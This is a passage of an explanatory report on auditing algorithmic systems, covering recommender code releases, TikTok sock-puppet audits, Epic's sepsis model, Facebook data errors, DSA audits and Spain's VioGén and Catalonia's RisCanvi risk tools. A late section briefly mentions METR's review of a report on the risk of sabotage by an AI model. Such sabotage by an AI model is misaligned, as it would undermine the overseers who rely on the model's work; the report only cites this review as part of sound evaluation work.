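Even a perfect paired test shows only that an input changes the result, not how. Published code may not explain this either. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced X's recommendations back through about 615,000 lines of code the company had released. They found 13 places where the working system depended on a model, service, list or setting that was missing from the release. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. For example, the released code multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user doesn't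 follow the account that posted it, but X can use a different number in practice. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the published code.

### Systems that change during or after an audit

An audit describes a system at a particular time. If the operator updates the system while the auditor is collecting data, the result is a mixture:

measured rate = w × old rate + (1 − w) × new rate

Here w is the share of observations made before the update. For example, if the old version wrongly rejects 30% of applicants, the new one wrongly rejects 10%, and 60% of the observations come from before the update, the auditor would report 22%, which is wrong for both versions. Plotting the results by date may reveal the change, but only if there are enough observations before and after it.

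Updates can be very large. X first released its recommendation code in 2023. Its 2025 update added more than 65,000 lines and gave Grok, its language model, a role in moderating and ranking posts. The release still contained old code that the new system didn't use, so an auditor who read all of it could have described a system that no longer existed.

Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tried to replicate earlier sock-puppet audits in January and February 2025, more than three and a half years after one of them. In each test they ran two bots at the same time, a control and one that differed from it in a single respect, such as its location or how long it watched certain videos.

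The original auditors found that following a creator influenced recommendations most, and that watching a video mattered about as much as liking it. Mosnar and colleagues found that watching had the strongest effect. TikTok's feeds had also become more varied. Two bots that behaved identically received feeds that were on average about 10% similar, compared with 35% in the older study.

The new result could partly reflect a fault in TikTok's website, so it does not show that TikTok changed its algorithm to give less weight to follows. When the researchers used the GDPR to request their bots' records, TikTok's files listed nearly all the videos watched but, for most accounts, none of the likes or follows. The same was true of ordinary accounts used only through the website. The recommender may therefore never have received those signals. If the website already had this fault in 2022, it could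 also help explain why Eticas found so little personalisation.

The result also depended on the measure of similarity. Under a strict measure, the feeds of bots in different countries had far less in common than those of the American controls. Under a looser one, similarity was about 65% between countries and 80% to 90% among the controls.

The replication took about nine person-months. One earlier team had published incomplete code, and the link to another team's code was broken. TikTok had changed its pages and added many more advertisements and live streams. It banned five of the bots near the end of the audit and another 15 afterwards. The researchers repeated some tests within a short period and found no significant differences, so chance is a less likely explanation for the changes since the original audits. They still could not fully separate changes in the algorithm from changes in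 the videos, the website and the method.

If an operator says it has fixed a problem, a regulator needs to be able to repeat the original test. Auditors can make this easier by publishing their code and saving dated records of what the system showed them. An old audit remains evidence of what the system did at the time, even if the operator has since replaced the system.

### Which claims the evidence supports

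An auditor may want to show that a harm exists, how often it happens, what causes it, or that it does not happen. Each claim needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Suitable designs |
|---|---|---|
| The harm exists | At least one verified case that the auditor can trace to the system | Complaints, interviews, individual records, test accounts |
| The harm has a certain rate | A complete or random sample of a defined population, with reliable outcomes | Published scores matched with outcomes, systematic scraping, representative data donation |
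| A particular factor causes it | Inputs that differ only in that factor, or random assignment | Paired CVs or advertisements, matched sock puppets, experimental user audits |
| The harm is absent, or too small to matter | A sample large enough to rule out any gap that would matter, for every relevant group and use | Large, repeated tests, usually with the operator's data |

Outside data can most easily show that a system sometimes behaves in a certain way. *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines* (Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Booking.com users who suspected that the site was inflating low review scores and tested this by submitting different scores and checking what the site displayed. A few such tests can prove that the behavior occurs, but they can't show how often. The evidence on Samagra Vedika, the Indian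 welfare system, had the same limit.

To establish a rate, an auditor has to know the size of the group the cases came from. A lender with a thousand complaints might have had 2,000 applicants or two million. A random sample of 300 applicants would be more useful for estimating the complaint rate, even if only a few of them had a complaint.

An auditor can show what causes a disparity without knowing how large it is among real people. The test with invented CVs found a gap of 12 points, but real applicants have different CVs, and the gap among them could be larger or smaller. Conversely, an auditor with complete records of a prison tool's scores and outcomes could calculate its error rates exactly without learning what produced them.

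The hardest claim to support from outside is that a disparity or harm is absent. If a system rejects 20% of both groups in a sample with 20 people in each, the true gap could still be about 25 points in either direction, and with 290 people in each group it could still be about 6.5 points. Similarly, if an auditor runs n independent tests and finds no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level, so a system that passes 300 tests could still be harming one person in a hundred.

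These margins account only for chance, not for a poor proxy, an operator that recognises test accounts, or a group the auditor never tested. A system can also pass one fairness measure and fail another. An auditor who finds no bias should therefore report which groups, measures and dates the test covered, and the largest gap the data cannot rule out.

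## Using an adversarial audit alongside an end-to-end audit

An end-to-end audit gives auditors far more evidence than outsiders have, but most of it comes from the operator. If the operator hands over an incomplete file, the auditors may have nothing to compare it with. An adversarial audit gives them a second source of evidence. Galdon Clavell recommends adding an adversarial audit for high-risk and unsupervised systems once they are in use.

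Unsupervised systems are on her list because they can adopt new variables and labels from their data without anyone choosing them. She calls this learning bias, and says auditors may find it only if they can study the system's effects on many people. Reverse engineering may be the only way to learn which attributes such a model uses. She gives no separate reason for including high-risk systems, but presumably the extra cost is easier to justify where mistakes do more damage.

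### Before, during and after the cooperative work

Outside testing can start before the operator has supplied anything. Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra (2025), in *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms*, describe black-box methods as a possible preliminary step. The end-to-end auditors can use the results to decide where to look first, which helps because, as Galdon Clavell accepts, an inspector may not have time to examine every source of bias. For example, if an outside test suggested that a hiring tool rejected people with career breaks, the auditors could begin with the variables that record gaps in employment.

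During the audit, outside evidence can show whether the operator's data are complete. Harpenau and colleagues warn that researchers who collect data through a platform's official interface must either trust that it matches what the system displays or find a way to check. One way is to record the activity of some accounts independently and then look for those accounts in the operator's files. If the files omit a share q of users at random, and the auditors look for n accounts, then:

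chance of noticing = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With 20 accounts, the auditors would almost certainly notice if half the users were missing, but would have only a 64% chance of noticing if 5% were missing. They would need 59 accounts to raise that chance to 95%.

After launch, an outside test can find effects that the developer's own tests did not measure. A well-documented example comes from American hospitals.

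### Epic's sepsis model

Epic, a hospital software company, sells a model that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic told hospitals that the model's AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan's hospital tested the model on their own patients and found an AUC of 0.63, as Malcom reported in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* on the university's news site.

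The researchers examined about 38,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Doctors still gave 60% of the missed patients antibiotics in time. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who did not get timely antibiotics, the patients an alert could have helped most.

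Much of the gap between the two AUCs comes from how each side defined sepsis. Epic counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics, so the model could get credit for predicting what a doctor already suspected. The Michigan team used a definition closer to official criteria and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, told Malcom that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

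Epic objected that the researchers had set the alert level too low, which would produce more false alarms. This is true, but it can't explain the low AUC, which does not depend on the alert level. A higher level would also have made the model miss even more cases. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at another hospital group that associated the model with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. An inaccurate alert might still save lives, but an association does not show that the model caused the reduction.

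The Michigan study was not strictly an adversarial audit, because the researchers were independent only of the developer. The hospital was running the model, so the researchers had its scores and the patients' records, and nobody outside a hospital could have repeated their work.

Later studies mostly support them. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the original model and found an average AUC of 0.65. In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital system can train on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. This time the independent result was in line with Epic's own range of 0.83 to 0.86.

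Even so, a hospital could not have relied on Epic's figures alone. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the four systems needed alert levels ranging from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale, and only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged at those levels had sepsis. Measured performance also still depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found that the AUC of one hospital group's version was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions they used.

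Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model in August 2025. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across their four health systems, so it may work acceptably in some hospitals, but each would have to test it to find out.

### The missing half of Facebook's American users

Facebook gave academics a huge dataset through Social Science One, a research consortium. The dataset recorded how many people viewed, clicked and shared each link that users had posted publicly at least 100 times since 2017. Researchers used it for about two years before anyone noticed that it left out roughly half of Facebook's US users.

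Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino discovered the problem in 2021 by comparing the dataset with Facebook's published report on its most popular posts (Smith, 2021, *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers*). Facebook had left out everyone with no detectable political leanings. It apologised, but researchers said they had lost months of work and that some doctorates were at risk. Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner added a note to *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook, 2017-2019* saying that their results covered only half of U.S. Facebook users.

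Checking known accounts might not have exposed this error, because the dataset contained totals for each link, not individual records. Even with individual records, an auditor whose test accounts all had clear political interests would have found all of those accounts in the data. Giglietto's comparison worked because Facebook's two sets of figures contradicted each other. It would have failed if Facebook had made the same mistake in both.

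One researcher apparently worried that Facebook was deliberately undermining their work, but the error in the data made the company look worse. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) recalculated their results with the corrected data in an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, and the share of clicks that went to fake news in December 2018 fell from 10% to 7%.

Even 7% was too high an estimate for Facebook as a whole. The figure was 2.5% in data from the measurement company Nielsen, which Allen and colleagues treat as representative. The remaining difference arose because the dataset excluded links with fewer than 100 public shares, and people are more likely to share fake news publicly. Facebook had not concealed this rule, but the rule made the data misleading for anyone estimating how common fake news was.

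Outside evidence can also confirm an operator's figures while raising doubts about its choice of measure. The Markup's *How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular Content* (2021) used feeds collected from a panel of volunteers. Ranking websites by how many people had seen them, as Facebook did, produced a top 20 similar to the company's, but ranking them by how often they appeared put many sensationalist sites ahead of mainstream news.

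### An experiment in which the platform changed

Researchers sometimes have much stronger guarantees of independence and still depend on what the operator tells them. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta, Facebook's owner, during the 2020 US election. They randomly gave some consenting users a reverse-chronological feed and compared it with the normal algorithmic feed. According to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academics had the final say over what they published.

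They found that the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed, which seemed to suggest that Facebook's algorithm protected people from misinformation. But in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the feed around the election, meant to make untrustworthy news less visible. The original paper had not reported these changes. In data from the period, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views had fallen by about 24%.

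The fall began on election day, with 51 of the experiment's 91 days left. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall and did not affect the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed would otherwise have had about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41% less. This estimate is rough because the two teams measured untrustworthiness differently, but it suggests that the original finding was too large rather than entirely wrong.

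*We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the study's researchers stand by their methods and results, and say they had warned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. Their paper acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. This caveat is fair, but few readers would have realised from it that Meta had changed the system during the experiment.

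The public still doesn't know exactly what most of the changes did or when they applied. Jackson, who helped write a leaked congressional memo on the changes, says the memo describes only 12 of the 63. Facebook stopped one of the changes, which demoted posts containing keywords about voter fraud, on 30 November, so the feed may have changed more than once before the experiment ended.

Bagchi and colleagues also relied on Meta, because their figures came from the same links dataset that Facebook had corrected in 2021. They note that the original researchers registered their plans in advance, whereas platforms don't register changes to their algorithms. A company that knew it was being studied could therefore alter its system to look better. There is no evidence that Meta did so here, and the election gave it an obvious other reason to change its algorithm. Still, a permanent panel of volunteers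 who saved their feeds could have shown, without Meta's help, that something had changed.

### One rule, tested from inside and outside

The DSA's yearly audits of the largest platforms allow a more direct comparison. Among other rules, auditors check the ban on using profiling to target advertisements at minors. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova and Pecher, 2026) reviewed how the first audit reports, including EY's on Facebook and Instagram and KPMG's on TikTok, dealt with this and two other rules on algorithms. It found that the methods were inconsistent and that the auditors' assessments of AI systems lacked technical depth.

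Auditors mostly use methods developed for financial reporting and IT controls, according to *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026). These methods are good at establishing whether a company has a rule and follows its own procedures, but they don't necessarily reveal what a 14-year-old sees. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) had already warned in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that traditional auditing firms would standardise the work and that subcontracting and tight deadlines would weaken it.

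*The DSA's Blind Spot* reports KInIT's sock-puppet test of TikTok, which checked the same ban from outside. KInIT found that TikTok's formal advertisements complied, which would support a favourable verdict from a compliance auditor. But the accounts posing as minors also received influencers' promotions that matched their interests. The DSA defines an advertisement as something a platform is paid to show, so a video that a brand pays an influencer to make can fall outside the ban. An auditor could correctly find that TikTok obeyed the rule and still miss most of the commercial profiling that children encounter.

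The comparison has some weaknesses. Solarova and Pecher work at KInIT, and their review recommends the kind of testing the institute does. The first audit reports also came out well before the sock-puppet study, so TikTok may have changed in between. The outside researchers could not see whether TikTok's recommender used the accounts' ages, or whether the company knew which unlabelled videos were commercial. The next auditor with internal access could check both.

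### Audit-washing

A weak cooperative audit may be worse than none, because the operator can cite it as proof that its system is safe. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* calls this "audit-washing". It cites a privacy assessment suggesting perfect compliance that Google submitted to the US Federal Trade Commission. During the period the assessment covered, courts had ruled against Google several times, including over possible violations of federal wiretapping law. The assessment measured the company against its own goals, so it could omit such evidence.

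An outside test makes such an omission harder, especially if the end-to-end auditors have to explain in their public report any outside finding that contradicts theirs. It can't help when nobody acts on the results. In 2020, auditors commissioned by Facebook published a highly critical report on its civil rights record. The company promised to adopt more of their proposals but said it would not adopt all of them. More evidence from outside would not have obliged Facebook to fix the problems the auditors had already found.

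Adding an outside test can even increase false assurance. If a test with a few sock puppets finds no disparity, the operator can say that two independent audits cleared its system, although the outside test was so small that it could detect only a very large disparity.

### Cost, duplication and timing

Outside tests can be expensive. Harpenau and colleagues note that auditors usually have to write new code for each system and rewrite it when the system changes. They may also need to buy phone numbers to verify accounts or pay people to take part. A platform's cooperation can make it much easier to get precise findings and to identify causes.

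Auditors therefore gain little by repeating every internal test from outside. If a bank supplies the decision and outcome for every loan applicant, a survey of 300 applicants would barely improve the estimate of its error rates. The auditors would learn more by using the survey to check whether the bank's file includes everyone who applied and to ask whether some people gave up before the system scored them. For low-risk systems with reliable records, a few such checks may be enough.

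In all three American cases, outside scrutiny came late. The Michigan study appeared about three years after Epic released its model, researchers used Facebook's incomplete data for two years, and the challenge to Meta's election experiment came almost four years after the experiment ended. An outside test planned from the start could find such problems sooner. The best schedule is probably a small test before the end-to-end audit, checks on the operator's data during the audit, and a repeat of the first test once the operator says it has fixed any faults.

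### Who should commission the outside test, and who should know about it

The operator is the worst choice to commission the outside test, because it could pick a sympathetic tester and would know when to expect the test. The end-to-end auditors are a better choice, but if the operator pays them, the outside team would also indirectly depend on the operator and would be part of the chain of subcontractors that Terzis and colleagues warn about.

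A regulator is usually the best body to commission the test of a high-risk system, provided it is independent of the operator. It could recover the cost through a fee on the companies it supervises, so that the operator pays without choosing the auditor. If a ministry runs the system, as with a prison risk tool, the ministry should not commission the test. An independent authority, or a foundation working with the affected community, would be more credible.

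The end-to-end auditors should know which questions the outside team is asking, but not the details of the test until the data have been collected. They talk to the developers constantly and could give something away by accident, such as by asking about a particular group of accounts. The outside team can deposit its full plan with the regulator beforehand, so that it can't quietly change the analysis later. It should also finish its analysis before it sees the internal findings, or it may look harder for results that agree with them.

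The two teams can then share everything. If the outside auditors name their test accounts, the end-to-end auditors can look up those accounts in the operator's logs and find out why the system treated them as it did.

The operator can help without learning the test's design. It could agree at the start not to sue the testers or ban their accounts for breaking its terms of service. It would then know that a test was likely, but not when it would happen or which accounts to watch. Complete secrecy would be wrong where a test could endanger people, for example by sending invented cases to a live hospital system. Someone responsible for the patients would have to know about the test and be able to stop it.

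## Using an adversarial audit in place of an end-to-end audit

Sometimes an outside audit is the only kind possible. This was the case when Eticas audited VioGén, the system Spanish police use to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. The audit raised important questions about VioGén, but some of its conclusions went beyond what its data supported.

Spain's interior ministry launched VioGén in 2007 and uses it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. When a woman reports abuse, an officer fills in a form with 35 risk indicators, such as whether the man used a weapon, and marks each one present or absent. The software adds up the weights of the indicators marked present and converts the total into one of five levels: "unappreciated" (negligible), low, medium, high or extreme. Officers can raise the level but not lower it. The level determines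 how much protection the woman gets, from follow-up calls to 24-hour surveillance. In 2019 the ministry added the H-scale, a separate calculation of the risk of homicide.

*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (Eticas, 2022) says that Eticas first asked the ministry for information and a meeting in 2018, and got the meeting only after a member of Congress helped. Eticas offered to audit the system from inside, confidentially and for free. Officials responded well but never accepted. In 2021 Eticas began a seven-month outside audit with the Ana Bella Foundation, which works with survivors of domestic violence.

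### The homicide records

Spain's judicial council publishes records of women killed by partners or former partners. Eticas selected the cases from 2009 to 2019 in the regions that use VioGén and found 126 in which the police had received an earlier report of abuse. Of these women, 55 had a protection order and 71 (56%) did not. Eticas counted the 71 as false negatives, meaning that VioGén had underestimated their risk.

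However, the records did not include VioGén scores, and judges grant protection orders. BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes a woman who died in a fire at her home in February 2025, after which police arrested her former partner. A court had refused her a restraining order although VioGén had rated her medium risk. Eticas' method would count her as having been rated "unappreciated" or "low" risk. Eticas acknowledges that its data reflect judges' decisions as well as the algorithm, but elsewhere it treats a missing order as a low score.

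This also weakens its best-known finding, that VioGén "systematically" gave lower scores to women without children. The records show only how many women had protection orders:

| Homicide victims who had reported abuse | Had a protection order |
|---|---|
| With children under 18 | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| With adult children only | 18 of 32 (56%) |
| Without children | 6 of 21 (29%) |

Eticas reports a 44% difference between women with and without children, but this is the gap of 19 percentage points (48% against 29%) divided by the overall rate. With so few childless women, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten, and Eticas compared five characteristics, which made it more likely that one would stand out. A judge might also have reasons to protect a mother that have nothing to do with her score. The finding is worth checking against VioGén's own data, but it isn't good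 evidence that the algorithm is biased.

The records also contain little evidence about the H-scale, because the ministry introduced it in March 2019 and the data end that year. Eticas correctly points out that about three-quarters of the homicide victims had never reported abuse, so VioGén never assessed them. This is a serious gap in protection that a better formula would not close.

### The interviews and the 95% figure

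An interviewer spoke by phone to 31 women whom police had assessed with VioGén between 2019 and 2021. More than 80% described problems with the questionnaire. Some had answered it in shock, just after an attack, and one had an anxiety attack and went to hospital. Another thought the score set the distance in metres for a restraining order. Of the 31 women, 48% described a negative experience with the system, 32% a mixed one and 19% a positive one.

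Eticas accepts that these percentages may not apply to everyone VioGén assesses, because all the women came through one foundation's network. But the interviews revealed a weakness that a study of the formula could miss. If a frightened woman leaves something out, her score will be wrong however good the formula is. A New York Times investigation, which The Star reprinted in 2024, found that a woman called Luz repeatedly got low scores because she was afraid to tell the police everything. After she worked with a specialist lawyer, her score rose to extreme and she received round-the-clock protection.

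The auditors also reported that police leave the score unchanged in 95% of cases, and concluded that VioGén is in practice an automated system. The figure comes from a 2014 doctoral thesis, but it is probably accurate, since officials gave the New York Times about the same number ten years later. It does not prove that officers defer to the software, because officers who thought carefully about every case would also leave most scores unchanged if the scores were usually reasonable. One way to find out would be to have officers record their own judgment before they see the score, which the researcher Ujué Agudo recommended to the newspaper as a better way of working.

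One of Eticas's most useful findings came from another thesis, written by one of VioGén's developers. The designers had set the boundaries between risk levels partly to match the resources available for protection. A "low" score therefore depends on how many women the police can protect as well as on how much danger a woman is in. Eticas overstates the effect when it says that funding cuts directly reduce a woman's chances of a high score, because the boundaries stay the same until someone resets them. The share of active cases rated medium or above actually rose from 6% in 2015 to 13% in 2021.

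### The ministry's defence

Juan José López-Ossorio, who helped create VioGén and leads the ministry's research on gender violence, dismissed the audit. "If you don't have access to the data, how can you interpret it?" he asked the BBC. The objection is fair for the claims about scores, but weak from a ministry that had not accepted the offer of an inside audit. He also feared that an outside audit could endanger the women whose cases are on file. That risk is real, but strict conditions on access could reduce it.

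The ministry's main evidence is that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. The ministry also says that only 0.03% of the 814,000 women who reported abuse were killed after an assessment. The fall in repeat attacks is encouraging, but Spain changed its laws and its policing over the same years, so VioGén may not explain all of it. *Policía predictiva*, an academic poster by Martínez, García and colleagues, also says that the few available data suggest a reduction in repeat violence, but that the lack of transparency keeps outside researchers from detecting problems.

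The developers have also published validation studies. In their study of the H-scale, the AUC was 0.80. The scale flagged 84% of the women who were later killed and 40% of the others, and 19% of those it flagged were homicide victims. These figures imply that about one woman in ten in the sample had been killed, which is hundreds of times the real rate. With the same error rates and a homicide rate of 0.03%, the result would be very different:

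share of flagged women killed = (0.84 × 0.0003) / (0.84 × 0.0003 + 0.40 × 0.9997) = 0.0006

That is about one in 1,600. The ministry is therefore right that homicide is too rare to predict accurately. The police also seem to use a stricter rule than the one in the study. According to Público's *VioGén detecta 27.885 casos activos de violencia machista en Andalucía* (2026), the ministry considered 13,464 of 104,666 women, or 13%, to be at higher risk of a very serious attack. The study's rule would flag about 40%.

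### A later count with real scores

Unlike Eticas, The New York Times was able to find the VioGén scores of women who were later killed. Reports from a judicial agency included scores for 98 of them, and 55 (56%) had been rated negligible or low risk. The ministry objected that some of the women were killed more than a year after their first assessment and others by a different partner. But it declined to release the scores of all 247 women killed after an assessment since 2007, which would have helped outsiders check how much these cases affected the result.

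A count of homicide victims alone cannot show whether the scores are better than chance, but the ministry's figures allow a comparison. In 2024, 83% of all active cases had negligible or low scores. If the scores were no better than chance, about 83% of the women killed should also have had negligible or low scores, but only 56% did. On these figures, a woman rated medium or above was about four times as likely to be killed as a woman with a lower rating. The comparison is crude because police reassess active cases and the homicides took place over many years. Still, VioGén probably identifies danger better than chance, even though it gave most of the women killed one of its two lowest ratings.

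### What changed in VioGén 2

The ministry introduced a new version, VioGén 2, in October 2024, according to Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática (2025), and a new police protocol took effect in mid-2025. The trade union CCOO says the protocol abolished the "unappreciated" level, which Eticas had criticised because it contained about 45% of active cases. Relabelling alone will not protect these women, but the change could help if they now get the regular reassessments that come with a low rating.

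There is no public evidence that the audit caused the change. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which created the protocol, cites 17 years of police experience and the need to combine several earlier instructions as the reasons for it. It also cites data protection and cybersecurity as reasons for the new platform. Its preamble does not mention Eticas or any other outside auditor. The audit may have added to public pressure, but so did the killings and the press coverage of them. The ministry had not adopted Eticas' main recommendation, an independent audit, when the BBC reported on the system in 2025.

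A specialist prosecutor called the new version a "good" tool in *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas* (Bolaños, 2026). But Madrid's regional government says that three of the last four women killed there since October 2025 had a low rating. *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos* (López Quiroga, 2026) reports that the region asked for an urgent review because only 1% of active cases were rated high or extreme. The national share in 2021 was about the same.

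In December 2026 the ministry was preparing another protocol, with new risk factors based on its analysis of dozens of killings and attempted killings, as Borraz (2026) reports in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*. Eticas could have contributed to this kind of analysis if it had seen the files.

### When substitution is justified

The VioGén case suggests four conditions for using an adversarial audit instead of an end-to-end one:

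- The operator has refused access or is taking too long. Eticas waited about three years. By the ministry's count, partners killed roughly 14 women a year whom VioGén had already assessed. An audit might not have saved any of them, but the number shows why auditors should not wait indefinitely. A written request with a deadline would prevent an operator from stalling with friendly meetings.
- The possible harm is serious. An outside audit costs a lot of effort for uncertain results, and it may ask victims to relive what happened to them. This is hard to justify for a minor inconvenience.
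- People outside can observe the system's effects. Women could describe their assessments, and the courts had recorded the homicides. In the Indian welfare case, families knew that their benefits had stopped, but nobody outside could test the matching software.
- The auditors have a lawful source of data. Eticas used public records, published research and interviews with women who had given their consent.

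A regulator that can compel access should normally do so, and use an adversarial audit only while it waits for that access. Auditors without this power should keep asking for access, because an adversarial audit leaves important parts of the system unexamined.

| Part of the system | What Eticas could learn | What it could not examine |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developers had built and tested one version on 3,907 cases | The case files, and whether they represented groups such as migrant women |
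| Design choices | The boundaries between risk levels in an older version | The alternatives that the designers rejected |
| Documentation | Studies, mostly by people involved in the system | Internal tests, and the terms of an agreement with the software company SAS |
| Security | About 34,000 people had accounts | Who opened which files, and how often the system failed |

Security is especially important because a leak could tell a violent man where his former partner lives, but an outsider cannot lawfully test it by trying to break into a police system. Even basic facts have been hard to get. According to Sánchez (2026), in *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema*, Spain's transparency council gave the ministry ten days in November 2026 to disclose the technical incidents in both versions of VioGén.

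### Whether partial access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that even black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit, and Eticas had less than that because it could not enter a test case. One of their reasons is that black-box tests give little help with fixing a fault. This is true of VioGén, where a low score for a woman in danger could come from the officer's answers, the weights or the boundaries between risk levels, and each would need a different remedy.

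The strength of the argument depends on the system. VioGén's form allows about 34 billion combinations of answers, but the formula only adds up weights. If the software displayed the total, an auditor could work out every weight with 36 tests, one with no indicators present and one with each indicator present on its own. A large neural network allows no such shortcut, so an auditor who sees only its outputs may miss failures that access to its internals would help find.

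By contrast, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box tests provide concrete evidence of what a particular system does and work on any kind of model. It goes too far in saying that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, since an operator that recognises a test can change the answers. Experiments by Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) support both sides, because access to the model's internals added little when the auditor was measuring a disparity but was essential when the developer falsified answers.

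The two positions are mostly about different claims. Casper and colleagues want audits that can support confidence in a system, which requires the auditor to look everywhere a serious fault might be. An auditor who wants to show that a system has harmed people needs only enough evidence to establish that harm. An adversarial audit can therefore replace an end-to-end audit for finding faults, but it should never be the basis for certifying that a system is safe.

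### What public evidence leaves out

Outside reviewers sometimes see evidence that an AI company has not published. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research and development. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), using the report and non-public materials from Anthropic. METR judged that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion.

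METR's review was cooperative. An adversarial auditor could also have criticised the published argument, but could not have known whether the unpublished materials answered the criticism. Outsiders can test a released model's abilities, but not safeguards that operate only inside the company.

Withheld evidence does not always affect a report's conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It stated that, except where noted, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers can know this only because METR had seen the redacted material. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 also listed public and non-public evidence separately, which helps readers see what they are taking on trust.

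An adversarial auditor has nobody who can tell them whether the hidden evidence matters, but they can at least name the missing facts most likely to change the result. For VioGén, these are the scores of all 247 women who were killed after an assessment, and the scores and later histories of the women who survived.

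## RisCanvi: one system, two audits

RisCanvi is the tool that Catalan prisons use to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend, become violent or break the terms of a sentence. Unlike VioGén, it has had both an outside audit and one based on official data. In July 2024, Eticas called it unreliable and unfair. Six months earlier, a data company working with the Catalan justice department had found that it performed about as well as similar tools abroad and showed no serious discriminatory bias. Most of the evidence behind the two audits is consistent, although their conclusions appear to conflict.

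### How the tool works

Antonio Andrés Pueyo and colleagues at the University of Barcelona designed RisCanvi for the Catalan government, which has used it since 2009. *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has 'substantial deficiencies,' audit finds* (Desmarais, 2024) reports that RisCanvi affected about 7,713 people in 2022. Staff are supposed to interview each prisoner every six months and record the answers as risk factors. The software gives separate risk levels for general reoffending, violent reoffending, violence in prison, self-directed violence (such as self-harm) and breaches of the sentence.

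The assessment has two versions. A short screening form has 10 factors and rates each risk as high or low. The complete form has 43 factors and rates each risk as low, medium or high. A prisoner who scores high for any risk on the screening form moves on to the complete form, and people convicted of violent crimes go straight to it. Of the 43 factors, 20 cannot change, such as the prisoner's age at the time of the crime, and the other 23 can, such as level of education.

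To score the risk of violence in prison, the screening form adds 3 points each for a history of violence, bad conduct in prison, and drug or alcohol problems. It adds 2 for a lack of money and subtracts 3 if the prisoner has been sentenced rather than awaiting trial. The cut-off is 5 points. A sentenced prisoner with a history of violence and no money scores 3 + 2 − 3 = 2, which is below the cut-off and therefore low risk.

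Experts chose these weights in 2010. The formulas for general reoffending and breaches date from 2017 and came into use in June 2019. They use logistic regression, which estimates the weights from past cases and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1.

The risk levels go into the reports that judges read when a prisoner applies for parole, and also influence prison conditions and rehabilitation programmes. Staff can change a level, but this may not help the prisoner much. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, June 2026) cites press reports of cases in which staff lowered a high rating and gave their reasons, but prosecutors still used the original score to oppose release.

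### The audit from outside

Eticas worked with the rights group Irídia on *Automating (In)Justice*. The auditors interviewed prisoners, lawyers, psychologists and others who deal with the system, and compared RisCanvi's risk factors with public data on reoffending. The data covered about 3,600 people released in 2015, and the auditors said it was the only public dataset available.

Eticas concluded that RisCanvi does not meet the required standards of reliability and fairness. Prisoners often did not know about the tool or their own risk level and had no legal support to challenge it. Many of the professionals who used it did not trust it or understand how it weighted risk factors. Eticas also found poor documentation and "arbitrary correlations" between risk factors, and reported that the tool's results were changed in fewer than 5% of cases.

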